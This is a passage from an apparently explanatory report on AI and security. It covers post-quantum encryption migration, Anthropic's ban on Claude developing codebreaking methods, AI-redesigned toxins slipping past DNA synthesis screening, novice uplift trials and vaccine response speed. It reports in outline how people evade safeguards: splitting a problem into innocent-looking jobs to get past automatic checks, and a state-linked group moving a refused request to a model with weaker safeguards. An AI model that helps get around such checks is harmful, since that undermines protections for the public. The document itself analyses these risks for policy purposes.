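Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to change their own encryption several years from now, but they now plan to do it in the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. NIST told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, and Soghoian says the agency will soon publish earlier dates for retiring the old standards.

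Key agreement is easier to change than signatures, because a software update can add a widely available hybrid method. A computer that still accepts any old, weak kind of signature can be fooled by a forgery of that kind, so the owner gets the full benefit only after removing support for all of them. The new signatures are also much longer, which is a problem for small devices and for systems that check many signatures at once. The smallest version of ML-DSA produces 2,420-byte signatures, compared with 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve method. The NSA advises operators who cannot switch yet to use P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA in the meantime.

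Soghoian fears that panic will lead to something like the worldwide Y2K repairs, but without the years of planning and testing. Outages in autumn 2026 gave this fear some support. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* also linked the NSA's November outage to patching. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, and that experts blamed hurried patches for some outages elsewhere. These patches repaired ordinary software, so they are not evidence that post-quantum encryption itself causes failures, but they show what can happen when many organisations change important systems at once. The same technicians may also have to handle both the patches and the change to new encryption.

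Because of these two risks, some networks should change their encryption faster than others. A network carrying long-lived secrets should change quickly and accept some disruption, because an outage lasts hours or days, while a secret that has already been recorded can't be protected by changing the encryption later. A water company may have few messages that anyone will want to read in 2050. Its greater concern is forged commands or updates, and it can reasonably test the new signatures for longer before relying on them.

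### What American intelligence could lose

The NSA also reads other countries' communications. Because its warning was public and the new standards are free to use, Chinese ministries can act on it too. If China changes its encryption first, American agencies could lose a source of intelligence while American traffic is still exposed. China's official elliptic-curve standard, SM2, also uses a 256-bit curve, but nobody has publicly said whether the flaw affects it.

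The size of this loss depends on how much the NSA learns by breaking codes. Soghoian notes that the documents Edward Snowden leaked described hacking, access to unencrypted communications, and weaknesses hidden in products and standards, but revealed very little about codebreaking. If most American intelligence on China comes from hacking computers and reading messages before they are encrypted, better encryption will not cut it off. If the NSA has its own mathematical attacks on encryption, they would be among its best-kept secrets, and outsiders would not know what it had lost.

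Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, speculates that the NSA already knew of an expensive attack on 256-bit curves when it left P-256 off a list of methods approved for top-secret information in 2015. On this theory, the agency kept quiet to protect its spying until AI models could find the attack too. But the omission is weak evidence, because the NSA could have dropped P-256 to get a larger safety margin.

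Wang's reasoning about secrecy is sound whether or not the history is true, because faster rediscovery weakens the case for keeping a cryptographic flaw secret, just as it does for a software flaw. At least two companies knew of this cryptographic flaw by November, and Beijing could soon have learned of it through a spy or a rival model. An attack that needs a lot of computing power would favour the United States for a while, but American companies and citizens also have a great deal to lose. Soghoian argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should take part in decisions about whether to keep such flaws secret, and doubts that the government's existing process for software flaws applies to mathematical ones.

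The loss would also be gradual. The United States, too, can collect encrypted messages now and decrypt them later, and if China switched to new encryption, that would not protect the recordings the NSA already holds. Those recordings would become less useful each year as Chinese plans changed and officials retired.

### The ban on codebreaking with Claude

On 8 December Anthropic changed its rules to forbid using Claude to develop "novel or improved methods to break widely used cryptography". Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to break encryption*, reports that the ban covers current standards, their planned replacements and the mathematical problems behind them. Automatic checks enforce it on Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, even for security researchers Anthropic has vetted. Users may still add encryption to an app or look for bugs in encryption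 code. Anthropic expects the checks to affect fewer than 6 in 100,000 Opus sessions, but says they may also block harmless work in number theory or on new encryption.

int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes a report of 30 November that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography. Chen feared that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

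Such rules bind only people who obey them or have no other model to use. They do not affect a Chinese state laboratory that runs its own model or a downloaded open-weight one. The ban may still slow some attackers. The Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in 2025 was using Claude, and losing access would hinder the group if Claude is better at this mathematics than any model it could run itself. That benefit would last only until the group had an equally good model, so the ban can prolong the American lead but cannot replace the change to new encryption. The checks may also miss some misuse, because attackers may be able to divide a mathematical problem into innocent-looking jobs as easily as that group divided its attack.

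Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That view is consistent with the ban if the companies keep testing codes themselves, as they say they do before releasing a model. But a few companies would then decide which codes to test and whom to tell.

TechSpot's *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to crack encryption* cites a Reuters report that the NSA wants to see significant discoveries first and is considering whether sensitive research should require a security clearance. Senator Ron Wyden objected that Americans would be no safer if AI companies stopped such research or let the NSA control encryption, because it is a national strength that "many sets of eyes" look for flaws.

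Wyden's objection applies especially to lattice-based codes such as ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Cryptographers trust a code after many people have tried and failed to break it, and these have had far less of this testing than RSA. The ban covers them too, so an independent cryptographer can no longer use Claude to look for weaknesses in the encryption that governments are telling everyone to adopt, while a Chinese laboratory can still use its own models.

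## AI-designed proteins and the screening of synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order check whether customers' orders contain dangerous sequences. In late 2023 a team led by Microsoft found that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that many of these checks missed them. Defenders found the weakness before any known attacker did, and they fixed most of it before telling the public. The checks mainly protect against individuals and small groups, because a state that wants a biological weapon can make its own DNA.

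### How synthesis screening works

A biologist can order the DNA that encodes a protein and receive it within days, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. Before making the DNA, a careful supplier uses software to compare the order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins, and its staff investigate any match. They also check who the customer is and whether the stated purpose makes sense.

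DNA is a string built from four chemical letters, called nucleotides. Each group of three letters specifies an amino acid, and a chain of amino acids folds into a protein. Several groups can specify the same amino acid, so two DNA strings that look different can produce the same protein. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that this is why screening tools compare the protein as well as the DNA.

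Comparing orders with a list of known dangers worked well while dangerous proteins came from nature. Related natural proteins resemble one another because they share ancestors, and heavily changing a protein usually stopped it from working, so an order that resembled nothing on the list was very likely harmless. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes the usual rule, under which the software flags an order if its closest match in a large database is a known danger and otherwise clears it.

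A protein's effect depends on its folded shape and a few crucial spots, and many different amino acid chains can fold into nearly the same shape. AI design programs are good at proposing such chains. Microsoft compares this to paraphrasing a sentence, which changes the words but keeps the meaning. Screening software that looks for the original sequence may therefore miss the redesigned version.

The makers of screening software can't solve this by flagging every slightly suspicious order, because almost all orders are innocent. Suppose a company receives a million orders a year, one of them malicious. If its software wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless orders, staff must investigate about 10,000 harmless orders to find the malicious one. James Diggans, head of biosecurity at the large DNA maker Twist Bioscience, said in Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity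 measures, study shows* (2025) that the company had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. That is reassuring, but the count can't include any malicious orders the software missed.

### What the Microsoft study found

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann first redesigned a single toxin while preparing for a workshop in October 2023. Nearly all of the new versions passed screening at four DNA companies, according to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The two then brought in makers of DNA and of screening software for a larger study, published in *Science* in October 2025.

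In the larger study, researchers used open-source design programs to generate about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, then ran the DNA encoding them through four screening tools. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the tools flagged nearly all the natural proteins but did much worse on the variants. Schneier (2025), in *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race*, quotes a news report that two tools did fairly well, one had mixed results and one let most variants through. *Science*'s news story *Made-to-order bioweapons?* puts the worst tool's failure rate above 75 percent.

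The makers of three of the tools then updated them, after which the software missed about 3 percent of variants, according to Science News. That figure probably refers to the designs most likely to work, which Horvitz writes in *The Paraphrase Project* were the ones the update did most to catch. It can hardly refer to all 76,000, because the tools generally did not flag the designs least likely to fold properly, according to the report that Schneier quotes. At a 3 percent miss rate, a buyer ordering the likeliest designs at random would have about 32 flagged for each one that got through.

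The researchers made none of the proteins, so the study shows that the software missed the designs but not whether the designs were dangerous. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall told Michigan Public that a laboratory test would be an important check but that treaties against biological weapons might forbid it. Other researchers later avoided this problem by testing the same approach on harmless proteins. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), the original team takes those results as evidence that current design programs may not be able to change a protein enough to evade the repaired tools while keeping it working.

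The same paper reports a harder test, in which the team cut the DNA for 5,505 of its designs into short pieces and screened the pieces. Two of the four tools still recognised the designs reliably from pieces of only 50 nucleotides, without further changes. Of the remaining two, one missed too many dangerous designs and the other flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better.

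Schneier expects AI to get better at creating dangerous things faster than it gets better at detecting their components. The 2026 results don't yet support this, but Wittmann and colleagues also expect comparison with known sequences to become less effective as design programs improve. If a program could produce working proteins that barely resembled natural ones, the present tools would be useless against them. The obvious replacement is software that predicts what a sequence does instead of checking what it resembles, but nobody has a version ready for use. Another approach is to hide a watermark in AI-designed proteins. *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, describes Google DeepMind's demonstration that this can be done without impairing the proteins. A watermark helps only with proteins from programs that add one, and a hostile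 state could use a program that doesn't.

### If a rival had found the gap first

The team treated its discovery the way security researchers treat a zero-day vulnerability. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the White House National Security Council, advised against distributing the first results, The Tech reports. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team worked confidentially for ten months on testing and repairs, and went public only after DNA companies had widely adopted the patches.

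*Science* rejected the first manuscript because it was too vague for other scientists to reproduce the work, according to The Tech. The missing details could help an attacker. The journal eventually accepted a system of graded access. The nonprofit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) keeps the data and code in several tiers according to hazard, and a committee decides who may see each tier. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system indefinitely.

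The ten-month repair was quick compared with the years that new encryption will take. Only a few firms write screening software, so a handful of updates could protect a large part of the industry. But the repair worked mainly because nobody hostile seems to have found the gap in the meantime. The design programs were open-source, so a rival with good protein scientists could have run the same experiment. The table shows how long DNA companies would have been exposed if a rival had done so, assuming the repair always takes ten months from the defenders' own discovery.

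| When a rival finds the gap (invented cases) | Months of exposure |
|---|---|
| A year before the defenders | 22 |
| At the same time | 10 |
| Six months after the defenders | 4 |
| More than ten months after the defenders | 0 |

A rival that found the gap first would have no reason to disclose it, so defenders would not start fixing it until they found it themselves. Secrecy would also be less useful once the rival knew. It would still hide the gap from criminals and amateurs, but it might leave smaller DNA companies unaware of something a hostile intelligence service already knew.

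A DNA company that keeps its records can run old orders through the repaired software and find out who bought any sequences it flags, which would give defenders an advantage they lack with stolen messages. Rescreening can't recall the DNA, but it could give investigators a name and an address, or at least a front company to look into. So a state that cares about deniability risks being identified later even if its order gets through today.

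A state programme has little need to take that risk. It can buy or build its own synthesis machines, or order from a domestic company that does what the government tells it. A gap in foreign screening would be useful to a state mainly for making a deniable purchase abroad or helping someone else make one.

### Who has to screen

Until recently, American DNA companies screened orders voluntarily. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a screening policy that takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check their customers, screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that NIST has verified, and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher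 who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. New machines may run only jobs approved by verified software. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that many older machines are already in use, and that the policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back but does not require it. The journalist 王 (2026) reported this and several other objections in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, written for a Chinese science newspaper. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but thought the 50-nucleotide minimum left a gap. Drew Endy of Stanford worried that NIST had a lot to do in little time without assured funding.

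The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. Those suppliers save money by not screening, which puts competitors that do screen at a disadvantage. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces a June 2026 open letter in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA companies asked Congress for a general requirement. A bill from senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require every company selling to American customers to screen, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Congress has not passed it, and NTI hopes for a combined bill early in 2027.

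Britain published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules as part of its Biotech Act in December 2025. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* also lists New Zealand among the governments that have put forward a screening framework, and criticizes them all for still concentrating on lists of known pathogens. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to meet them. That incentive is much weaker for a company that sells mostly in its own country.

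China has had a general biosecurity law since 2021, but there is little public evidence of how strictly its DNA companies screen domestic orders. Chinese specialists share at least some of the American worries. Tsinghua CISS (2026), a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, asked in August whether existing safeguards were still sufficient now that AI can turn biological knowledge into designs and experimental plans. It also asked how to measure how much AI helps its users, rather than how often a model refuses.

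### How much AI helps a novice

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest public experiment on this question, run in the summer of 2025, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the biological safety filters switched off. The rest had only the internet. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks on harmless tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Their only training was in safety and, before they were assigned to groups, in how to use a chatbot.

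Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, such as keeping cells alive (69 percent against 55 percent), and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

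The experiment had only nine successes in total, so even if AI had doubled the chance of completing the core tasks, it would more often than not have failed to show this. The results still make a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely.

People disagree about why the effect was small. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice and can't be learned from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' notebooks and conversations and found that many had failed for a simpler reason, because they used the wrong DNA pieces or the wrong method. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces before starting the hands-on work. The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, of whom 12 (21 percent) finished the task. But only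 29 had used the right pieces and the right method, which puts the completion rate at 41 percent (12 of 29). The models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might well find a larger effect.

AI already makes a big difference in biology work that needs only a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. Nearly 90 percent of participants said the models' safeguards gave them little trouble. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. McKelvey is the official who had advised Microsoft to be careful with its results.

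Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with existing weapons and a higher one for help with new kinds. It first turned on stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model would be of real help. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would warn of a sudden jump in ability.

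In Britain, Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic intelligence service MI5, also warned on 13 October that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports his warning alongside the AI Security Institute's findings that models had improved on biology questions but still struggled to design a common piece of laboratory DNA from start to finish.

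### What a state programme would gain

None of this evidence is very informative about states. A state programme already has trained virologists, laboratories and years to work, so it has little use for the basic help a novice needs. It might benefit from AI that designs proteins or speeds up expert research, but, for good reasons, nobody has published a trial of such AI in weapons development.

The few public results on Chinese models concern knowledge. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) presents Chinese AI as a serious and growing threat to American security. According to the translation in 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), its evidence on biology is that DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6 percent on the text-only questions of a virology test on which people with relevant training averaged 22.6 percent. CNAS concludes that Chinese models may rival American ones in this field, but acknowledges that the most rigorous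 studies of AI and biological weapons have never included a Chinese model. The Chinese editors introduced the report as a product of confrontational thinking and told readers not to take it as objective fact.

The score shows that an open-weight model had good virology knowledge by January 2025. It doesn't show that the model could make anyone better at building a weapon, since the American models in the laboratory trial also did well on biology tests. Chinese virologists also had such knowledge long before DeepSeek existed.

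Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), which covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, gives more direct evidence of what researchers in rival states ask for. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes its five biological cases, some of which involved state money or a military institute. In one, a group tied to a military research institute asked Claude for help with a grant application for research on making a virus more dangerous. When Claude refused, the group took the request to another company's model with weaker safeguards. In a separate search covering 30 days, Anthropic found about 35 biological research projects linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, and judged most of them to be ordinary civilian science.

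Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological defence at George Mason University, told Gounder that these cases could not establish any link to a state weapons programme. All the pathogens are current public health problems, so scientists have good reasons to study them, and the American military also pays for research on infectious diseases. Some of the users had hidden their location, which might mean they were concealing work on a weapon, but they might equally have been scientists who wanted the best available tool and lived in a country where Anthropic doesn't sell it.

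Governments have made firmer accusations. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans these weapons but provides no inspectors, so outsiders have little means of settling such disputes. In its 2024 report on arms control, the US State Department said that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes, and that it could not determine whether China had eliminated one that American officials believe it once had. All three governments deny having such weapons. Russia has accused the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Washington denies, and China blames the United States for blocking an inspection system in 2001.

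Most analysts think biological weapons serve states poorly. They act slowly, their effects are hard to predict, and a contagious disease can spread to the attacker's own people and allies. A state with nuclear weapons has a more dependable way to deter its enemies. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, citing the weapons' "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences." But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly built the largest programme in history, so poor military value doesn't guarantee restraint. AI could also weaken the case against these weapons if it made their effects easier to predict, though there is no public evidence that it has.

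A lone attacker may fail because they can't get the materials, but a state mostly has to be deterred, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), which summarises a policy analysis. Better screening therefore helps against amateurs and terrorists but does little to slow a rival government. To defend against a government, a country depends on the threat of retaliation and on how quickly it can detect a new disease and produce vaccines and drugs.

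## How fast a country could answer an engineered disease

In December 2020 Britain authorised the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine, 326 days after a Chinese team published the virus's genetic sequence. Nobody had ever produced a vaccine against a new disease so quickly, but Gavi's *Could we get a pandemic vaccine in 100 days?* reports 70 million cases and 1.6 million deaths in that time. An engineered disease might spread faster or kill more of the people it infects.

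Responding quickly to an engineered disease is a security advantage that a country could lose to a rival. A state that could protect its own people sooner would have less to fear from a disease that reached both countries. It might also control the factories and ingredients that the other side needed. Sherwood-Randall, in *Deterrence by Resilience*, argues that a fast response also deters attacks, because an attacker will be less confident of gaining anything. Tune (2026), in *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout*, describes a Pentagon initiative with a similar aim, "collapsing traditional timelines" so that no adversary benefits from a biological attack.

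The best-known target is to have a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a threat. It comes from *The 100 Days Mission* by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccine development. The Covid vaccines that CEPI (2022) studied took 326 to 706 days from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence.

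### Where the 326 days went

Moderna and American government scientists settled the design of their vaccine two days after the sequence appeared, so instant design by AI would have saved only two days. A volunteer received the first dose on day 65. Moderna and Pfizer both began large trials on day 198, Pfizer announced on day 303 that its vaccine worked, and Britain authorised it on day 326.

Researchers designed COVID-19 vaccines so quickly because they had studied related coronaviruses for years. They already knew which viral protein to copy and how to hold it in the right shape. For a virus from an unfamiliar family, this work could take months or fail altogether, so AI could help much more.

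The large trials were slow because they had to wait for people to fall ill. Pfizer's had about 43,000 volunteers, half of whom received a placebo. Its main result was based on 170 cases of Covid, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group, which gives an efficacy of 1 − 8/162, or 95 percent. If 20,000 people receive a placebo and one in a thousand catches the disease each week, it takes eight weeks to collect 160 cases. AI can help choose towns where the disease is spreading, but it can't make volunteers there fall ill sooner or shorten the three weeks between doses.

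| Step | Covid-19 | How much AI could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Weeks of unnoticed spread | Somewhat, if someone is collecting samples |
| Sequencing | Days | Little, because it is already fast |
| Design | 2 days for Moderna's vaccine | A lot for unfamiliar viruses |
| Testing in people | March to December 2020 | Little |
| Manufacture | Started before the trials ended | Somewhat, through better yields and fewer failed batches |
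| Distribution | Four months before every American adult was eligible | Very little |

Governments can also save time by accepting more risk. In June 2020 China let its armed forces use CanSino's vaccine before final-stage trials. A rival that did this again could protect its soldiers months before a more cautious country protected anyone, but those soldiers would bear the risk of an unsafe or ineffective vaccine. CEPI warned that countries should pursue the 100-day goal only with the right safeguards.

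Preparing trials beforehand is a less risky way to save time. Sherwood-Randall wants major American hospitals to keep permanent trial teams with contracts already negotiated. Scientists can also test prototype vaccines for each family of viruses in advance, so that they only need to adapt one in an emergency.

### Noticing the outbreak

The 326 days began when the sequence was published, and the virus had already been spreading for weeks by then. Doctors may mistake an early outbreak for flu, and an attacker is unlikely to announce one. INSS, a research institute at the US military's National Defense University, cautions that even the best detection systems can't guarantee early identification of a new agent. In *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026), the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat found persistent weaknesses in early detection during the 2025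 outbreaks of mpox, Ebola, measles and other diseases.

Sewage can reveal an infection before patients reach a hospital. The American wastewater system, which began in 2020, mostly tests for a short list of known viruses, so it may miss an engineered one that resembles none of them. A separate airport programme takes nose swabs from arriving volunteers and samples waste from aircraft. In August 2023 it found one of the first known cases of a new Covid variant, BA.2.86, in a traveller from Japan.

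Metagenomic sequencing avoids this problem by reading all the genetic material in a sample and using software to look for anything unfamiliar. It is expensive because the new virus makes up so little of the sample. If one fragment in 100 million comes from the virus and a laboratory needs ten such fragments to raise the alarm, it must read a billion fragments. If it reads ten billion, it can raise the alarm when the virus is a tenth as common, which is more than six weeks earlier in an outbreak that doubles every 14 days.

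AI can help pick out suspicious genetic fragments and perhaps show that someone engineered them. CGSR (2026), a summary of a workshop at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, also predicts that AI will help trace an attack to its source. But people must still collect and sequence the samples. Sherwood-Randall recommends legal requirements for how much of the country is monitored and how quickly threats are detected, with a dedicated fund to pay for the monitoring.

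### What AI has done for vaccines and drugs

AI has made the biggest difference to antibodies, the proteins that bind to a virus and can block it. An injection of antibodies protects almost at once, while a vaccine needs time to train the immune system. In June 2025 Chai Discovery reported testing no more than 20 antibodies designed by its AI model, Chai-2, against each of 52 targets. For half the targets, at least one design bound successfully. Earlier computer methods often needed thousands of attempts. But binding to a target in a laboratory is only the first requirement for a treatment.

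Viruses can also mutate until existing antibodies stop working, as happened with Covid. In 2025 a Stanford-led team described a group of AI agents that redesigned four small antibodies against newer Covid variants. The team made 92 of the designs, and two bound better to recent variants while still binding to the original virus. None of the designs had been tried in patients.

Trial results are more common for ordinary drugs than for emergency ones. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease, and to design a drug, rentosertib, against that target. In a trial of 71 patients in China, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. Insilico took about 18 months to choose the molecule, and more than four more years passed before it published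 these results. A much larger trial would have to confirm the benefit.

The best-tested computer-designed vaccine, SKYCovione, is older than any of these. Scientists at the University of Washington designed it for Covid, and South Korea approved it in 2022. In its final trial, with about 4,000 adults, researchers compared antibody levels with those from AstraZeneca's vaccine instead of waiting for people to catch Covid. This saves a lot of time, but it requires an earlier vaccine for comparison, which a new disease doesn't have.

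The design tools have probably improved a great deal since these results. Better tools make the first candidate more likely to work, which matters because a failed candidate can delay the response by months. They do much less to shorten the trial of a candidate that works.

### What each fortnight costs

Suppose an outbreak has 1,000 cases when scientists publish the sequence, and the number doubles every 14 days. After t days the number of cases is

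1,000 × 2^(t/14).

This gives about 141,000 cases at day 100 and 10 billion at day 326. The second figure is more than the world's population, so the outbreak would have ended before the vaccine arrived. Saving 14 days at any step halves the number of cases when the vaccine is ready.

| Invented case | Day 100 | Day 200 | Day 326 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cases at the start | 141,000 | 20 million | More than everyone alive |
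| Noticed four weeks earlier, at 250 cases | 35,000 | 5 million | 2.6 billion |
| 1,000 cases, with 15% less transmission | 14,000 | 190,000 | 5 million |

The last row assumes that the reduction starts on the first day and that patients infect others about a week after catching the disease.

Real outbreaks don't follow this formula for long. People stay at home when they are frightened, survivors become immune, and the weather can change how fast a virus spreads. Any of these would slow the growth, so the figures for day 326 are especially unreliable. The formula also overstates how soon a vaccine helps, because authorisation protects nobody until people get their injections. If vaccinating people took another 60 days, the 141,000 cases would become 2.8 million.

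More detailed modelling also finds a large benefit. Imperial College London's *Imperial modelling shows 100 Days Mission could have saved 8 million lives* estimates that a Covid vaccine ready in 100 days could have prevented 8 million deaths.

### Is the United States keeping pace with China?

In 2022 Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. Its 2025 report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, warned that China was "quickly ascending to biotechnology dominance" and that the United States had three years to act. The report asked for at least $15 billion in federal funding over five years, mainly to attract private investment, and summed up its strategy as "make America innovate faster, and slow China down."

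The commission's most relevant evidence for an epidemic is a 2024 industry survey in which 79 percent of American biopharmaceutical companies depended on Chinese companies for at least part of their production. If China withheld supplies in a crisis, the United States might design a vaccine or drug quickly but have no factory to make it. Other parts of the report are much more speculative, such as a scenario in which Beijing withholds a cancer cure during a conflict over Taiwan and a warning about genetically enhanced Chinese "super-soldiers". The $15 billion would support biotechnology in general, so only part of it would speed up the response to a disease.

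More recent evidence suggests that China is strongest in the steps that AI shortens least. NSCEB's *U.S. vs. China* (2026) reports that, as of 2024, China started more clinical trials each year than any other country. China also had partnerships with 43 companies to build pilot plants for biological manufacturing, while a comparable American programme had announced three plants and opened none. An NSCEB newsletter (2026) cites a survey in which the United States still led in biotechnology innovation overall, but China was the clear leader in clinical development and supply chains. If AI makes good designs easy for everyone to produce, China's strengths in trials and manufacturing will matter more.

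By June 2026, Congress had enacted 26 provisions based on the commission's recommendations. But BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025) notes that the commission had finished its report before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars of university research funding and pushed out a quarter of the staff of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines. Congress later resisted some of the cuts, giving the National Institutes of Health $48.7 billion when the administration had asked for $27.9 billion, according to BioCentury's *Spending law a rebuke to proposed White House biomedical cuts* (2026).

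### The cancelled mRNA projects

An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that the body uses to make a harmless piece of a virus. To make one against a new disease, a manufacturer changes the instructions and keeps most of the process the same. That is why the first two Covid vaccines to finish large trials were mRNA vaccines.

On 5 August 2025 the American health department, HHS, began ending 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The projects belonged to the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to develop medicines for emergencies. HHS had already revoked a contract of nearly $600 million with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine in May, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the data showed that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect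 effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu." He wanted to move the money to vaccines that would keep working as viruses mutated, and the department gave whole-virus vaccines as an example. The department let some late-stage contracts finish and did not cut other uses of mRNA.

AJMC reported that the vaccine specialist Paul Offit called the decision "just wrong" and thought it could leave the country vulnerable in a future pandemic. Jerome Adams, surgeon general in Trump's first term, predicted that it would "cost lives", according to BioPharm International (2025).

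Kennedy had a point about infection, because protection against catching Covid faded within months and new variants weakened it further. But the vaccines kept protecting much better against severe illness, which matters most in an emergency. CIDRAP's *Comprehensive review affirms that COVID mRNA vaccines are safe, effective* reports a review that found substantial benefits and rare serious harms. Whole-virus vaccines also have a poor record on the point Kennedy raised. China relied heavily on them against Covid. In Hong Kong, which used both kinds, two doses of the Chinese vaccine protected older people less well than two doses of an mRNA vaccine. Whole-virus vaccines are also usually slower to make, because the manufacturer has to grow the virus.

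The United States still has mRNA vaccine technology. The FDA approved the first mRNA flu vaccine in August 2026 (CIDRAP, *First mRNA flu shot gets FDA approval*). A commercial flu vaccine keeps mRNA factories and staff busy between emergencies, which partly makes up for the lost federal projects. But BARDA exists to pay for vaccines against diseases that may never appear, which private companies have little reason to develop.

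The government also estimates a large funding shortfall. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), from the federal preparedness agency that includes BARDA, puts the cost of vaccines, drugs and tests for emergencies at $66.9 billion for 2025 to 2029. If spending stays flat, $33.5 billion of that will be unfunded. The estimate for BARDA and the national stockpile is $15.8 billion for 2027 alone, but the president's 2027 request for all of ASPR was $3.3 billion, $355 million less than in 2026.

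Agencies tend to estimate their own needs generously, and this estimate ignores competing priorities. More money would not guarantee a faster response. In CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, Prashant Yadav, a medical supply specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, criticizes the budget for lacking a cohesive plan. Still, a fifth of the estimated need seems unlikely to pay for a response three times as fast as the one to Covid.

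### Protection that works against an unknown disease

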